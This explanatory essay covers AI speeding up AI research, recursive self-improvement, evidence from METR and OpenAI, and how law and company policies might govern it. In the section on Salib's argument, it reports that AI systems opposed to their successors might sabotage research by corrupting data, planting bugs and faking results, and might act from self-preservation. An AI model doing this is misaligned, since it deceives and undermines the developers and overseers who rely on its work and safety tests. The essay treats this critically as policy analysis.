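Most of the rules described so far apply once a company offers a system to others. Before that, a laboratory may use an AI model for months to write code and run experiments for the next model. How much this matters depends on whether AI speeds up research only once or each gain makes the next one come sooner.

### Good's argument and a simple model

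In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

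The argument leaves out how long each step takes. If every improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could slow down even as machines go on designing better machines. Economists describe this with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency (the amount of AI work a given set of chips can do) doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that the first doubling of total effort takes 12 months. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but the AI workforce is now 2^r times as productive. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before:

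| Doubling of research effort | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Total time | 135 months | 60 months | 34 months |
| Gain in software efficiency | 5.7 times | 32 times | 181 times |

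When r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is 1, progress is exponential, with doublings at a constant rate. When r is above 1, progress accelerates, and at 1.5 the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall as software approached the best that the chips allow. The model can't predict whether this would happen after two more doublings or twenty.

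Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. In the model above, the tenth doubling would take about three and a half years if r were 0.8, but under four months if it were 1.2.

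### The limits set by experiments

The model assumes that more research labour is enough. In practice, researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If compute stays fixed, doubling labour multiplies the rate of progress by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. An r measured while companies were adding both people and chips would therefore overstate what AI labour could do alone. That r would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

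More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments, which lowers that figure again. The size of this effect depends on whether small experiments remain informative as the leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* with data from four AI laboratories. In the basic version of their analysis, labour could substitute for compute. When they allowed for the rising cost of experiments on near-frontier models, labour and compute became complements, so a shortage of either would hold research back. Four laboratories are too few to settle which version is right.

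### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

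The main public measurement is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year.

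Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. That reason is believable, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions had happened. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that they extend to the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has to rely mostly on METR's judgement on this question.

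The 80% figure is the most disputed. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and that once those chips are counted, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The two estimates partly measure different things. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, with labour accounting for 55% of the gain and chips for 45%. But the company might not have bought the chips if AI had not made them more useful.

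Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to the amount of help that researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The steps are:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If growth in training compute has not sped up, methods must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
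2. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments in roughly equal measure. Labour alone would then have to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed by now is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold increase, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match, but this is weak confirmation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the company's reliance on a staff survey, partly because people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Another METR researcher, Kwa (2026), used this figure and standard economic assumptions to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but some colleagues at METR disagreed.

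### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a plausible range that extended above it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe,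 but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic made its next statements in documents for investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended prospectus in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a second amendment of 10 November in which it said it had met it. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was unsure. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

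A threshold based on forecasts can take effect earlier than one based on measurements, because a doubling has been under way for months by the time it is visible in the data. But nobody outside the company can verify its forecasts, and the company also wrote the threshold.

### OpenAI's pretraining data

Later that month, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the scores of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

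AI help with research is one possible cause, but there is a more ordinary one. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum user notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated ideas and then used chips it already had, the curve would bend sharply without any help from AI. This explanation fits the timing well, but the loss figures can't show whether people or AI did the research.

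General measures of capability also stayed on trend, although the loss did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use additional output. OpenAI's data are therefore weaker evidence of AI-driven acceleration than the assessment at Anthropic.

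### Faster research and autonomous self-improvement

All this evidence concerns people doing research with AI. In autonomous recursive self-improvement, AI systems would choose the questions, run the experiments, judge the results and train their successors without needing a person at any step. One way to distinguish the two is to ask what would happen if a laboratory's staff were away for a month. At Anthropic in May 2026, people still chose which research problems mattered, so the work would soon have lost direction without them, however much code Claude wrote.

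People limit the speed of research as long as some of it depends on them. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on a field depends mainly on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If AI did 90% of the tasks instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research could be at most ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit would be a hundred times, and at 100% it would disappear. A laboratory could therefore see fairly modest gains until shortly before full automation, and a rule that took effect only after a large speed-up might leave very little time before that point.

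*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than Davidson had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate by itself. For progress to do so, better models must supply much more research labour, that labour must be useful without more chips, and the research must produce still better models. The first link now looks much stronger to Davidson. On the second, a doubling of speed without a shortage of compute rules out some pessimistic theories, but the shortage could still come later.

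Researchers disagreed about this before the new data. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop where some participants expected full automation and others regarded AI tools as an ordinary extension of existing software. The measured doubling makes the second view harder to defend, although the data do not yet show AI systems building their successors without people.

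### Salib's argument that an AI would not improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) uses the premises of writers on AI risk to argue that self-improvement is less likely than they assume. They hold that a capable system can have almost any goal, that most goals give it reason to preserve itself and gather resources, and that nobody knows how to give a more capable system the goals its creator intended. Salib points out that these premises also hold when the creator is an AI, so a system that built a stronger successor might be creating a rival. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors, and claims only that a goal-directed system would act as if it had such motives.

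Salib argues that an AI could not simply copy its goal into its successor. His example is a factory system trained to make paper clips. The system earned its rewards by bending metal, so it may have come to value bending for its own sake. A successor trained on the same reward might discover that casting clips from molten metal is faster, and come to value casting. The owner would call that an improvement, but by the first system's standards the successor is wasting metal. The first system can copy the reward, which is written in code, but not the goal it acquired, which is scattered across billions of weights that nobody can read. Even an exact copy could be a competitor if the goal is to maximise the metal that the system itself bends.

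Whether an AI would see the danger in time depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise the risk, improve itself and align a successor, which means making sure the successor shares its goals. Salib expects these abilities in that order because each seems harder than the last. Most people can follow the argument about risk, a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

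That condition is the part of the argument most open to attack. Companies build AI systems, and they can commission the next one regardless of what the current one would prefer. Salib concedes that people might push capabilities to superhuman levels directly. They have a market incentive to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop" and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The acceleration of 2026 shows that research can speed up without a self-interested AI's agreement, though it does not show that Salib is wrong about what such an AI would do.

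An AI that expected its developer to build a successor anyway would also gain nothing by refusing to help. It could do better by taking part and influencing what the successor valued. If its main goal were to do what its developer asked, a successor that did the same would not threaten it.

Some improvements carry little of the risk that Salib describes. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its tools while its model stayed frozen, so any goals in the model's weights did not change. Salib's argument is strongest against retraining, though Salib also finds difficulties with copying and faster hardware as ways around the problem. The argument does not cover tool-like systems that have no awareness of their own goals. People could use these systems to improve AI, and Salib considers them a serious danger.

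Where the argument holds, it is less reassuring than it seems. Salib suggests that AI systems opposed to further progress might corrupt researchers' data, plant bugs and produce false results that lead nowhere, and he presents this as a way humanity might be saved from superintelligence. For a laboratory that relies on AI for most of its code, this would be sabotage, and a system able to do it could also corrupt the safety tests.

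### What the EU AI Act covers before release

If companies decide whether this research happens, the law has to cover the work they do before they sell anything. Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on an AI system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. It separately exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

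The exemption does not cover real-world tests, and it has other limits. An AI system can count as put into service when a company in the EU starts using it itself. Under Recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a company's purely internal use, but only if that use is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A laboratory whose unreleased model writes the code for its commercial chatbot might struggle to meet the first condition. A laboratory that uses its model only to run experiments for the model's successor has a much better case for exemption.

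Once a model with systemic risk is on the market, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to assess and reduce risks that may come from the model's development or use. If a company uses a model it already sells in Europe to help train the next one, that work arguably falls within the duty. The clearest gap is a model that a company never releases. An American laboratory could use such a model in California to build three generations of successors and have no duty under the Act until it brought one of them to Europe.

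The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the code lists self-improvement and models that autonomously create or improve other AI as possible sources of that risk. Signatories also agree to decide whether to continue developing a model by comparing its risks with criteria they set themselves in advance.

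### SB 53 and the company's own policy

California's SB 53 applies more directly to internal work. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months, but the summaries are not open to the public.

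The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. Faster research is not itself on the list, so a company could double its pace of research and report no increase in catastrophic risk, as long as it judged that its models remained under control.

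SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research and promises safeguards, California could penalise the developer for not providing them. But the developer can amend the framework if it publishes its reasons. A vague promise is also hard to break, so the law may encourage companies to promise less.

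Policies vary in how precisely they define the danger. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets a "critical" level for self-improvement. A model would reach it by matching a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The speed test is clear enough for an auditor to apply, but a model would meet it only after months of fivefold progress.

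The clearest disclosure so far may have come from securities law, which was not written for this purpose. American investors can sue over a material false statement in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to correct "may imminently meet" once it decided that the threshold was met. But this duty of accuracy protects people who buy shares, and a laboratory funded only by private investors has no public prospectus to correct.

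### The White House Accord

The main federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

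An auditor inside a laboratory could examine how AI contributes to research months before any product exists, which a check at the point of sale cannot do. METR's work at Anthropic took a small team nearly three months and required access to some of the company's most sensitive data. It also showed the main weakness of such audits, which is that the public has to rely on the auditor's reputation if the company can redact most of the important evidence. The standards due in January could require auditors to give their unredacted reports to a government agency. Otherwise, an auditor who finds dangerous acceleration may be able to do little more than tell the company.

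### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, November 2026). The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

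The companies' statements help the plaintiffs, because a company that has described a danger to the public cannot easily tell a court that the danger is fanciful. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. California's Unfair Competition Law also allows a court to order a business to stop a practice, whereas most tort claims lead only to compensation.

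The obstacles are still considerable, starting with the rule that private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to oppose a practice, so the non-profits may be able to meet it too. They would then have to persuade a judge that developing a powerful model is unfair even though it has not yet harmed anyone, and that a court rather than a legislature should decide whether an industry may continue. Californian judges have often declined to use the law to settle complex questions of economic policy. A narrower order, such as one requiring outside audits of automated research, would be easier to justify and enforce.

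### Defining and verifying a ban

Proposals aimed specifically at self-improvement are a few years old. In March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The same year, *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, proposed banning AI that improves other AI and requiring licenses to develop powerful models. Company leaders now use similar language. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

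A ban on AI that improves AI, taken literally, would make every leading laboratory's present work illegal, along with many ordinary programming tools. A ban on improvement without human approval avoids this problem but depends on what approval means. If a laboratory's agents propose 600 changes a day and a careful review of each takes ten minutes, the reviews take 100 hours a day, which is work for about a dozen full-time reviewers. A company under pressure could employ two and let them approve whatever passed the automatic tests. People would still be approving every change, but the research would be effectively autonomous.

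Legislators could instead limit something they can measure. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and wait at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is simple to measure and hard to improve by training for the test. But as Kaplan notes, it does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Laboratories held at a limit on loss would put more effort into that stage, which has its own alignment problems.

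Tadepalli prefers to restrict the compute that companies use for research. Chips are physical and use a lot of power, so inspectors can count them. But under Greenblatt's formula, halving research compute slows progress by only 27%, because 0.5^0.45 is about 0.73. To halve the pace, a regulator would have to remove nearly 80% of the compute. The limit would also become less effective over time, as better software let companies learn more from each experiment.

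Inspectors would also need to know how the chips were being used, since the same data centre can answer customers' questions in the afternoon and run research agents at night. A licence could require companies to log how they divide their computing, record which changes people had reviewed, and give inspectors the unredacted evidence. This is more practical than a ban because the regulator could tighten the conditions as it learned more. It would still have to decide what level of acceleration should stop the work, and experts with months of access at Anthropic could say only that the true figure there might be nearer 1.3 or 3.

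A licence in one country would not bind laboratories elsewhere, and Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. An international agreement would require each government to let foreign inspectors see how its companies train their models, which Anthropic was unwilling to show even to its domestic competitors. A smaller first step, suggested by the journalist Kelsey Piper and supported by Mowshowitz, would be for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the evidence behind METR's conclusions before deciding what to prohibit.
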